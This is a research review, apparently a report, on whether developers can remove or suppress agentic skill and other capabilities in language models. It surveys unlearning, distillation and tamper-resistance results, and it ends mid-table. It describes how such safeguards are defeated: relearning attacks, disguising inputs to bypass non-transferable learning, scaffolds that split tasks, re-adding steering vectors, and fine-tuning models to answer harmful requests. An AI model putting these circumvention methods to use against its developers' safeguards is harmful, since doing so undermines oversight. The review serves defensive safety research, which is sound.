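SOPHON extends earlier work on non-transferable learning (NTL), which trains a model to perform well on one kind of data (the permitted domain) and badly on another (the blocked domain). Companies wanted this mainly to stop customers from using a model outside its license. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) rebuilt SOPHON and four NTL methods on a common image network and attacked all five. The two domains were CIFAR and STL, collections of photographs of the same types of object in different styles. Attackers had a tenth as many images as the original training set.

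The table gives accuracy on the blocked domain. An undefended model trained only on the permitted domain scored 65.7% there.

| Defense | Before attack | After training on labelled blocked images | After training on altered permitted images | After training on unlabelled blocked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL | 9.9% | 37.8% | 44.3% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 15.9% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
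| H-NTL | 9.9% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 42.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 43.6% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 72.9% | 60.1% | 56.7% |

Each figure is the best result among attacks of that type. The SOPHON result probably overstates how easily the original would break, because this version was already weak before any attack. It scored 69.5% on the permitted domain, where the undefended model scored 88.2%, and it scored well above chance on the blocked domain. But its recovery to 72.9% is close to what Deng and colleagues got in their own longer runs.

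Training on altered permitted images worked better than training on labelled blocked images for all four NTL methods, though only slightly better for one. This doesn't mean the methods resist direct attacks. When Hong and colleagues trained the CUTI-domain model on labelled blocked images, its accuracy on permitted images fell from 85.1% to 13.3%, which suggests the training had broken down. Deng and colleagues had fine-tuned an NTL model on a blocked task with more data and a different network, and it reached 84.4%, about level with an undefended model.

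The attack that uses permitted data, TransNTL, exploits a side effect of the defense, which is that NTL models also do badly on slightly altered permitted images, such as blurred ones. The attacker trains the model to give the same predictions on altered images as it gives on clean ones. Repairing this weakness also restores most of the blocked ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean permitted images had little effect on most of the defenses, so it matters how the attacker uses the permitted data. Of these image experiments, TransNTL is the closest parallel to harmless text bringing back removed facts.

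An attacker may not need to change the model's weights. In *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to make blocked images look like permitted ones. To preserve the object in the picture, they had another network turn the disguised images back into the originals and penalized any difference. The disguise also had to make the defended model as confident as it was on permitted images. With 1% of the permitted data, this raised accuracy on blocked images by up to 55.7 percentage points. The model could evidently still recognize the objects once the images no longer had the blocked style.

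NTL blocks a style of input but must leave the model able to recognize an airplane. It is therefore an imperfect example of removing a skill, but a fairly good analogy for a tool-like model, which must still be able to read an error message and suggest a command. If a safeguard withheld those abilities only when the input looked like part of a long task, an attacker could write a scaffold that presents every step as a separate request. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on such a safeguard, but the image results make its success a serious possibility wherever the protection depends on recognizing the context.

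### A thin layer over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does to a skill inside a model. They trained small language models on tasks such as counting how often a given letter appears in a string generated from an artificial grammar. They then took a model that could count a's and fine-tuned it to count b's instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

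The models took this shortcut when they had little training on counting b's before fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The fine-tuned model computes g(C(x)), where C is the original ability and g makes a small change to its result. Two tests supported this account. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and damaged the counting of b's. A simple linear classifier could still read the number of a's from the model's activations, although the model no longer output it.

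They then retrained the models to count a's. Models that had often counted b's in their original training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning had stopped them from counting a's. Those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The old ability therefore gave a large advantage in some cases and a moderate one in others. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate also did more damage to weakly related abilities, so gentle fine-tuning usually produces a wrapper, but other results are possible.

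A test with more natural language gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues used models that wrote simple children's stories and could include features such as a plot twist on request. They fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 88% of the models' stories contained a twist, compared with 31% for a model that had not trained on twists before. By 3,000 steps the difference had disappeared, with 75% to 94% for the retrained models and 81% for the comparison model.

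Those percentages are rough. All but one match a count out of 16, which suggests that each came from about 16 stories. The loss is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the retrained models reached a lower loss on stories with twists than the comparison models ever did.

Fine-tuning a capable agent to stop after one step would probably add a wrapper, because the training rewards a small change in behavior and doesn't require the model to lose the underlying ability. Studies of models trained to hide a coding or math ability have generally found that a little fine-tuning on good answers restores most of it.

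### Perfect imitation, fast relearning

These models may not have unlearned well enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by making the unlearned model's behavior nearly perfect. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and a comparison model on the English half only. For arithmetic, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mixed with English text. Its comparison model saw no multiplication or division. They call the comparison models oracles because each shows how a model would behave if it had never learned the removed skill.

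Next they trained the full model to match the oracle's outputs on both the material to keep and the material to remove. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the full model had almost completely lost Korean, or multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues then trained the models on the removed skill for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the best result at each point. The imitating model relearned much faster than the oracle. But when they trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the same oracle, it relearned about as slowly as the oracle did. The two imitators ended with almost the same outputs, so the difference in relearning almost certainly came from what the first one had kept in its original weights.

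This is probably the best evidence that a developer can't confirm removal by watching what a model does. It also makes a better loss on outputs look unpromising, since such a loss can hardly do more than make the outputs match those of a model that never learned the skill. If a developer trained a capable agent to imitate a model without agentic training, we should expect the agentic skill to return quickly, even if the imitation were perfect.

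The removed abilities are only partly skills in the sense that matters for agents. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, so a model could memorize all 400 possible pairs. But many were word problems, such as sharing 24 cookies among students, which also required the model to work out which operation to use. Korean requires a large vocabulary as well as grammar and spelling. Getting the same result for such different abilities is reassuring, but neither requires a model to act and respond to what happens.

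### Starting again in new weights

The random-start result suggests a defense. A developer has no oracle, because training one would mean filtering the whole training set and starting again. But the developer can use distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, and the teacher can be an ordinary unlearned model. Lee and colleagues used gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to make models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each unlearned model into a student with random weights. The distillation data still included the unlearned subject, but the student learned from the teacher's suppressed predictions instead of the correct answers.

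The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. RMU gave a weaker result in arithmetic, perhaps because its teacher was worse. The original model scored about 87% on both halves of the arithmetic test. After unlearning with maximum entropy, accuracy was 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, compared with 62% and 6.8% after RMU.

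Full distillation took as many training steps as the original training. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding its weights completely:

θ′ = (1 − α) · θ_u + α · β · N.

Here θ_u is the unlearned weights and N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. α sets how far θ_u shrinks, and β sets the size of the noise. If both are 1, the result is a completely new network. The developer then repairs the damaged model by distillation until it does at least 95% as well as its teacher on the material to keep, or has gone through the original training data once.

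More damage (a higher α) gave more protection but took more computing to repair. For Korean, protection rose roughly in proportion to the computing used, and an α of 0.2 already helped. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining took. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, which may matter more than the reduced computing, since labelling everything is often impractical.

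In the same experiments, RepNoise lost much of its protection as the attacks got longer. So did SAM-unlearning, which trains a model to withstand small changes in its weights. In a separate set of WMDP tests, attacks on RepNoise were much more effective when attackers borrowed UNDO's idea and slightly shrank and perturbed the weights before relearning.

UNDO was less effective on a model that people actually use. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to make WMDP biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn. It slowed relearning in every configuration they compared, but it also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 4.88 percentage points. The overall trade-off between the two was no better than with other methods.

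Lee and colleagues had used an α of only 0.25. At 0.6, the value they used to compare methods on Korean and arithmetic, Gemma's general knowledge score after repair was 25%, no better than guessing, down from 55% originally. They suspect that they didn't distill for long enough. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, whereas repairing the small models at the same α had taken about 20% of the original data for arithmetic and 35% for Korean. The same shares for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large developer could pay for that, but nobody has shown that it would work.

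Distillation is also more limited for agents, because the student learns whatever the teacher's outputs show. An arithmetic teacher that has unlearned multiplication never has to show it, but a tool-like teacher has to show every ability it shares with an agent. Distillation could therefore keep from the student only the parts of agentic skill that never appear in answers to bounded requests.

### Removing coding, math and tools from language models

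Most of the evidence on larger language models is about whether a skill disappears, and much less is about how easily it returns. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 180 papers, treats a capability as an abstract thing to forget, alongside biases. Researchers usually turn a request to forget something abstract into a set of examples and unlearn those. This makes the task manageable, but a model can get worse at the examples without losing the capability they represent.

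*Reveal and Release* (2025) removed a model's coding ability by prompting the model to write its own forget set, a method that is useful when labelled examples are scarce. Starting from the problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the model produced 1,009 different solutions, compared with 374 in the original dataset. The paper used these solutions as the forget set and school math problems as the retain set. After training, the model solved none of the problems in a harder version of the coding test but could still do math.

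A developer could build a forget set for agentic skill the same way, by recording a capable model's trajectories as it attempts tasks. But the coding score was measured right after unlearning, and a program with one misplaced symbol fails its tests just as one written by a model that knows nothing about coding would.

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* describes two ways of switching off a skill without any training. Neuron Adjust finds the neurons whose typical values differ most between the skill to forget and the skill to keep. Whenever one of them takes a value more typical of the unwanted skill, the method usually shifts it towards the range typical of the other. Key Space Detection looks at many neurons together and draws a box around the values they take on examples of the unwanted skill:

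μ − α·σ < v < μ + α·σ.

The vector v holds the neurons' current values, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations on the examples. If every value falls inside the box, the software stops the model and returns a message that the query is invalid. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with α = 15 contained nearly all the math questions, and no coding questions entered it until α passed 20. Across tests on math, Python and seven human languages, Key Space Detection usually cut performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80%, while performance on other skills and general knowledge fell by less than 10%.

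These are good results for a company that runs its own model. In an open-weight release, neither method offers more protection than a content filter, because both are extra calculations that leave the weights unchanged, and an attacker can skip them.

ToolDelete is designed to make a model forget how to use chosen tools while keeping its other tools and abilities. Even if the removal were permanent, the model could still act as an agent with the remaining tools, and a scaffold could describe a replacement tool in the prompt. So we would learn little about agentic training by testing whether the model can relearn the deleted tools, whatever the result.

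*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* is slightly closer because it suppresses an agent behavior. It uses RL on whole trajectories in simulated environments to discourage an agent from looking up unlearned facts. An attacker with the weights could presumably run similar RL with the reward reversed, and would start from a model that is still a working agent.

### How far small skills can stand in for agency

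Several failures first seen with facts also occur with skills. A skill returns quickly when the developer has only changed the outputs of a model that still has its old weights. Jain and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both found this with proper comparison models. SOPHON failed under longer training, as defenses of facts and refusals had. The NTL attacks recovered a blocked ability from permitted data, and in one case without changing the weights. Other failures haven't yet been seen with skills. These studies don't show whether unrelated text can bring back a skill, or whether a shared format matters as much for skills as it seems to for invented authors. None of the studies used RL as the attack.

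The failures are a better guide to large models than the successes are. A large model has learned many abilities related to any one skill, so after suppression it should have at least as much left to rebuild from as a small model does. Henderson and colleagues succeeded by making a tiny model no more useful than random weights. Doing the same to a large model would mean making very expensive training worthless for one purpose while preserving its value for every other. Distillation worked best where the researchers could afford to repeat a large share of the original training, and it worked less well on Gemma, where they couldn't.

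These tasks differ from agentic tasks in more than size. Counting letters, multiplying and classifying a photograph each end with one answer that is right or wrong, and none requires a model to detect that its last action failed and try something else.

The closest example involving a real agentic skill is still Chung and colleagues' mathematics model, which quickly regained tool calling. This result agrees with the wrapper finding, but accurate tool calls are only one part of running a long task. Together with the controlled experiments on small models, it gives fairly strong reason to expect that agentic skill would return quickly if a developer only suppressed it in the original weights. The case for distillation as a defense against agentic training is much weaker, because it rests on abilities that a developer can separate cleanly from what the model should keep.

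A developer could test this directly with Lee and colleagues' design. They could take a model from before agentic training and one from after it, train the later model to imitate the earlier one on bounded requests and long tasks, and distill the result into fresh weights. Training all four models on the same trajectories and RL tasks would show how much of the skill had survived each step.

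## Can agentic skill be separated from the abilities a tool-like model needs?

An unlearning method makes a model worse on the forget set and holds it steady on the retain set, so the developer has to decide which text goes where. With gradient difference it is easy to calculate what a bad decision does. Suppose the same text x ends up in both sets, with a weight of λ_f for forgetting and λ_r for retaining. It then adds

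λ_r · ℓ(x) − λ_f · ℓ(x) = (λ_r − λ_f) · ℓ(x)

to the loss, where ℓ(x) is the cross-entropy on that text. If the weights are equal, training ignores the text. If λ_f is larger, the model loses an ability the developer wanted to keep, and if λ_r is larger, it keeps one the developer wanted to remove. Two different texts that exercise the same ability cause a milder version of this conflict.

The forget set is also usually only a sample of the behavior to be removed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two aims that researchers often confuse: untraining, which reverses the effect of particular examples, and unlearning, which removes the whole behavior that those examples represent. An unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained by the same procedure on the same data without any examples of the behavior. Untraining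 three pictures of circles achieves little if the model can still learn about circles from thousands of others.

Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviors for which S_full makes sense, excluding general abilities such as detecting edges in images because so many different examples contribute to them. Agency looks more like edge detection than like a set of facts about influenza. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that a capability may come from records nobody can identify, and that a convenient forget set can leave some of them out. The developer's own agentic training data form a well-defined subset, but a model trained without them would still have most of the abilities that agentic training builds on.

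### One bug fix, part by part

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that invoices dated the 31st are missing from a monthly report. The agent decides to find the code that selects the dates, correct it and run the tests. It calls a search tool and finds a line that assumes every month has 30 days. It replaces the 30 with a call to `calendar.monthrange`, a Python function that looks up the length of a month. The tests fail, with a message that Python can't compare a whole number with a pair of values. The agent works out that the function returns both the weekday on which the month starts and the number of days in it. It changes the code to use only the number of days and runs the tests again. They pass, and it stops.

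| Part of the trajectory | A bounded request that needs it | Could a tool-like model lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Any request | No |
| Planning | "How should I track down this bug?" | Only if it never has to advise people on long tasks |
| Writing code | "Write a function that returns the length of a month" | No |
| Calling a tool | "Look up today's exchange rate" | Yes, if the product has no tools |
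| Reading an error | "What does this message mean?" | No |
| Trying again | "I tried your fix and got this error" | Hardly, because users ask follow-up questions |

The last row is the most difficult for a defender. When a user pastes an error into a chat, the model suggests another fix. In an agent, the scaffold sends the error instead, and if the scaffold drops the label that marks tool results, the model can receive almost the same text as in the chat.

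An agent needs very few abilities that a tool-like model doesn't. It has to start tool calls without prompting, keep working accurately over many steps, and recognize when it has finished. A developer could try to remove only these abilities.

### Where procedures come from

A forget set is easier to build if the model learned the unwanted ability from a limited number of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such documents in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents affected the probability of the answers given by two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as the slope of a line between two points.

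For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions but 7.4% of the mathematics questions. For the larger model, they included the answer to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, whatever the numbers were, and many showed how to calculate a slope in algebra or code. Posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange appeared among the most influential documents for mathematics ten times as often as expected by chance.

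Developers can look for documents that state a fact they want to remove, but to remove a procedure they have to look for documents that demonstrate it. For debugging, those are probably programming forums, manuals and code, which a tool-like model also needs.

The study gives weaker support to the idea that reasoning draws on more widely spread data. The models relied less on each document for mathematics than for facts. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning drew on more widely spread data. Ruis and colleagues say this may be noise. They also searched only a small sample of the training data, and calculating a slope is very different from recovering after a failed test.

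Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a related difference inside the weights. They split weight matrices in the open-weight model OLMo-2 7B into directions and ranked them by the curvature of the loss along each, averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that matter for many texts rank high, while those that matter for only a few rank low because their effects mostly disappear in the average.

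Removing low-ranked directions from three layers left the model able to recite only 3% to 16% of the passages it had memorized. It kept 66% to 74% of its original score on mathematics and 74% to 86% on questions that required remembering a fact. When the questions came with a text containing the answer, it kept 93% to 99%, and on logical reasoning it kept 95% to 106%. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

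The agent in the invoice example mostly reads the code and error message in front of it and reasons about them, which are the kinds of work that survived. If those abilities use shared directions, a developer can't remove them without damaging nearly everything else. But arithmetic, which is also a skill, suffered more than factual recall did, so the division isn't simply between facts and skills.

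This could also be a problem for one of the better defenses against relearning. Xiao and colleagues tried to keep unlearning away from the dominant components of a model's activations, because relearning reverses changes there fastest. If agentic skill depends mainly on shared directions, the changes that last longest would hardly affect it. The two studies define their directions differently, so this is a guess, but it would be fairly easy to test.

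### Damage where the boundary was clearer

Removing biology knowledge with TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, also damaged the model's ability in school mathematics. The two should be separable, since school mathematics has almost nothing to do with pathogens. Qi and colleagues tested both of TAR's released biology models against the original, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Original | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
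|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Varied reasoning problems | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming problems | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have put the loss of ability at about ten points. The other ability tests require written answers, and on those the model often wrote nonsense. Qi and colleagues also asked 100 harmless biology questions and measured the perplexity of the replies, which is roughly how poorly another language model predicts the text. It rose from 3.8 for the original model to 16.4 for the second TAR model. As the last row of the table shows, removing biology knowledge also seems to have weakened the model's earlier safety training. A developer suppressing agency might therefore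 release a model that is less agentic but more willing to help with harm.

Tamirisa and colleagues found evidence on the other side. They took a model that TAR had protected against biology knowledge and fine-tuned it on economics texts. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. A version protected against chemistry knowledge gave a similar result. So a TAR model can learn something harmless without losing its protection.

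This doesn't contradict the damage that Qi and colleagues found, because a damaged model can still improve. Some of the five-point gain may even come from repairing what TAR had broken. The training also used a low learning rate, 0.000002. At higher rates the biology knowledge came back, both in Rosati and colleagues' attacks and when Qi and colleagues trained on TAR's own retain set.

Economics is also an unusually convenient choice of harmless subject. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that honest users must keep forget-set material out of their training data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. A company can easily keep virology papers out of an economics dataset, but it would struggle to keep error messages and second attempts out of its customer-support logs. A TAR-style safeguard against agency would therefore probably degrade the fine-tuned models of many customers it was supposed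 to leave unaffected.

The damage to general knowledge did come with some protection against attacks. With the tamper-resistance term at a weight of 1, the model scored 62.5% on general knowledge outside biology, and attacks brought its WMDP biology score to 39.9% on average. At a weight of 4, the figures were 54.7% and 35.2%. RMU kept general knowledge at 65.8%, close to the undefended model's 67.3%, but attacks brought its biology score back up to 64.9%. This trade-off can be avoided, since Xiao and colleagues' combined method resisted relearning with little loss of general knowledge. But that method also had the advantage of targeting a subject with its own literature.

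An unlearning method that works for biology may also be wrong for agentic skill. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* applied an RMU-style objective, designed for dangerous knowledge, to toxic language, and toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%. An objective designed for toxicity cut it by 6% to 24%. This second objective trained a separate detector at each of several layers and pushed the activations away from the direction each detector had found. On Llama 3.1 8B, changing only one or two layers achieved little. The paper compares knowledge with a habit of speech, so it doesn't tell us what would work for a skill, but it is a good reason not to assume that running RMU on trajectories would work.

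### The case for a narrower target

A developer could leave the shared abilities alone and damage only a narrow part of agency. The best evidence that such a part exists is about the decision to call a tool.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what makes Qwen3-8B call a tool. Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model that begins every tool call with the same special marker. The researchers wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed by one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference in layer 24 activations over 300 pairs to get a single vector. On new pairs, subtracting the vector stopped every tool call, and adding it always produced one. The same vector worked for web searches, database queries and emails, and the researchers found the same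 mechanism in seven models.

The vector had less effect in realistic agent tasks. Gong and colleagues tested it on trajectories from a telecom customer-service benchmark, with 16 to 43 tools available and thousands of tokens of history. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of tool calls, compared with 1.5% for a random vector of the same length. So the vector does affect whether the model calls a tool, but in a long task other parts of the model also contribute to tool calling.

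Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose between tools. They averaged the activations from a few example requests to get a vector for each tool. Adding the difference between two of these vectors switched the model to a chosen tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models. In the Gemma and Llama base models, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, the right tool could be identified from the activations even though the models wrote the calls badly. This is only tentative evidence that choosing a tool and writing the call are separate abilities. A program given only the user's request identified the tool about as well, so the activations may reflect little more than the topic.

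I think these results are fairly good evidence that tool calling is separable, but they give little support for removing it as a safeguard. An attacker with the weights can add a missing vector back, much as others have edited out the refusal direction, which Gong and colleagues compare to their own. A scaffold can also detect "now run the tests" in the model's ordinary text and run them. Retraining is easier too when the missing part is narrow, because the attacker has less to teach. Chung and colleagues' mathematics model needed only 100 trajectories to regain most of its tool calling.

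Persistence over many steps is a more promising target. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated it from planning and knowledge with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A developer of a tool-like model would want to release something close to this, a model that is reliable for one step but unreliable over many.

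Unfortunately for the defender, the weakness shrinks as models improve in general. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones with the same first-turn accuracy, and models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate for longer still. Some of the decline came from the models seeing their own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the history with a correct one, accuracy at turn 100 was much higher. An attacker might get part of this benefit without any training by using a scaffold that deletes failed attempts from the history.

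Sinha and colleagues also give a formula for how far a model gets. If it completes each step correctly with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can finish with probability s is about

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. To limit the model to 14 steps by lowering its accuracy, the developer would have to make it get one step in 20 wrong, and users with bounded requests would notice. The developer could instead make accuracy fall only as a task gets longer. That would leave short requests unaffected but make long conversations worse, and nobody seems to have tried to make such a weakness last through fine-tuning.

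Persistence may not be a single ability either. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same family of Qwen models on a counter that only goes up by one, and they kept it accurately where they had lost track of the running total. How long a model lasts therefore depends partly on how hard each step is, and handling harder steps takes abilities that a tool-like model also needs.

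### What a low score would mean

Developers can use WMDP to check for dangerous knowledge with little effort and no scaffold. Even so, the first TAR model's low score depended partly on the question format. Tests of agency can go wrong in many more ways because they measure a model and its scaffold together.

Gong and colleagues' experiments show that the prompt can greatly affect how often a model uses tools. A scaffold normally includes a template that shows the model how to write a tool call. With only this template in the prompt, Qwen3-8B called a tool almost every time, even when asked just to discuss some code, but it almost never did so without the template. A tester who left the template out would therefore record hardly any tool use from a model that works well as an agent.

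An agent's ability to recover from mistakes also depends on how it chooses its actions. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared agents that picked one step at a time with agents that looked ahead and judged where each option would lead. After an early mistake, the agents that looked ahead consistently recovered, while the others rarely did. If a developer tested a protected model only while it picked one step at a time, the model might seem unable to recover from errors, but an attacker could then add lookahead.

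Testing single steps would avoid most of these problems. The developer could stop the invoice trajectory at the failed test, show it to the model and ask what to do next. This takes little compute and barely depends on the scaffold. But a good tool-like model should also pass a single-step test, because the developer wants it to explain errors and suggest fixes. The developer therefore still needs long tasks to measure the agentic skill it wants to remove.

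A more convincing test would run the protected model and the original agent on the same long tasks with several strong scaffolds. If the original succeeds with a scaffold and the protected model fails, the scaffold is less likely to be the cause of the failure. The developer would still have to tune each scaffold separately for the protected model, since one built for the original may depend on the call format that the safeguard broke.

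## How does agentic training differ from the attacks these defenses were tested on?

Developers of tamper-resistant models usually test them with supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred to a few thousand harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer. The answers are short and recognizably harmful, and the model could usually have written something similar already. People who train agents use longer, harmless examples or let the model learn from its own attempts, while others build agents without any training.

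### Long examples of harmless work

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on only 78 trajectories. The model's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long software and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Of three larger sets of agent data, one with 10,000 examples raised the original score to 47.8%, and those with 260 and 7,610 examples lowered it.

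There are only 78 trajectories, but they average about 42,400 tokens each, or 3.3 million in all, including tool results. When Feng and colleagues trained their defense on harmful questions, they limited each question and answer to a combined 1,344 tokens. An average trajectory is as long as about 32 exchanges at that limit. The trajectories also took skilled work to produce. Four doctoral students worked through each task with GPT-5, retrying until they succeeded.

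GLM-4.5 was already a capable agent. Its developers had trained it for agentic work, and it scored highest of the four untuned large models in the main comparison. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, rose from 17.0% to 34.3% when trained on the same data, still below the larger model's starting score. The result is therefore good evidence that someone can refine an existing agent with very few examples, but weak evidence about whether they can turn a tool-like model into an agent that way.

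The gain may also be fairly narrow. The training tasks come from the same two kinds of work as the benchmark, and the paper's example of a user request, building the board game Gomoku, is also one of the benchmark's ten tasks. On other tests of coding and tool use, run without the command-line software the students had used to record the trajectories, the average score rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

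### What it costs to make an agent

Trajectories no longer have to be expensive. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent by SFT alone for about $2,000, including the cost of generating the data. It solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and 54.2% with a longer context window. According to *Open Coding Agents*, the project announcement from Ai2, training took 40 GPU-days or less on two GPUs. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* reports that $400 is enough to match earlier open-source agents and $12,000 to match leading industry models.

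The savings come from how the project makes its data. A stronger model, the teacher, gets a vague instruction to fix something near a randomly chosen function. It makes a change and writes a description of it. The teacher then starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change. The software compares the two results with

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|,

where P₁ is the set of changed lines in the first attempt and P₂ the set in the second. If half the lines of the first change reappear in the second, for example, r is 0.5. Nobody has to write or run tests. Stricter checking made little difference at the scales that Shen and colleagues tried. They argue that a trajectory is valuable for the skills it shows, such as finding a way around a large program, even if the final code isn't fully correct.

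They also released 200,000 trajectories that anyone can download. This weakens one of the few advantages defenders seemed to have, which is that good trajectories cost more than question-and-answer pairs.

An RL update takes longer than an SFT update because the model has to attempt whole tasks first. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) found that an RL step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step for a 9-billion-parameter model on a customer-service benchmark. The paper's own method, which contrasts an expert's actions with worse ones at the same points in a trajectory, took 1.6 times as long as SFT. Total costs are still modest. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports spending about $1,700 to train an agent for long research questions, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier agent of the same kind. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports the compute needed for RL on a 9-billion-parameter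 coding agent.

| Project | Training | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | SFT, 32-billion-parameter coding agent | Up to 960 GPU-hours |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Brief SFT, then RL, research agent | 753 GPU-hours |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | RL, 9-billion-parameter coding agent | 168 to 401 GPU-hours per run |
| Feng and colleagues | RL on harmful questions, models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | 1.3 to 1.8 GPU-hours |

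The projects used different chips and models, so only the large gap in the last row is meaningful. Agentic RL took roughly a hundred times or more as much compute as RL that makes a model comply with harmful requests. A defense that multiplied the compute needed for training would therefore hinder someone building an agent far more than it would have hindered the attackers in earlier tests.

The defense would still have to multiply the cost of training by a lot. A factor of 10 would raise the cost of the $2,000 coding agent to $20,000, which a small company could afford. Raising it to $1 million would take a factor of 500. These figures assume an ordinary starting model. A protected model with less agentic skill would need more training, but no one has measured how much more.

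### Learning from scored attempts

SFT can teach actions the model would never have taken itself, while RL can only reinforce actions the model already takes sometimes.

Suppose an agent has just seen a test fail. It repeats its last edit 75% of the time and reads the error message 25% of the time. In four attempts, it repeats the edit three times and fails, scoring 0 each time. It reads the message once and succeeds, scoring 1. As in the earlier example of a group with one success, the advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

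The model computes a raw score z for each option and converts the raw scores into probabilities. A simple update changes each raw score by

Δz = η · average over attempts of A_i · (e_i − π).

Here A_i is the advantage of attempt i, π is the option's current probability, η is the learning rate, and e_i is 1 if the model chose that option in attempt i and 0 otherwise. For reading the message, the average is (1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 4, or about 0.43. For repeating the edit, it is −0.43. With η at 0.5, the probability of reading the message rises from 25% to 34%. In a real model, the update changes the weights that produce the raw scores, so it also affects what the model does in similar situations.

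The model already read error messages sometimes, so nobody had to show it how. The RL update also changes little of its other behavior, which may be why RL does less damage than SFT. Feng and colleagues compared RL and SFT as attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same hardware and similar training times.

| Model | Harmful answers | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hazardous questions answered correctly |
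|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 7.8% | 89.4% | 57.2% | 15.0% |
| SFT, low learning rate | 22.8% | 87.6% | 57.1% | 30.4% |
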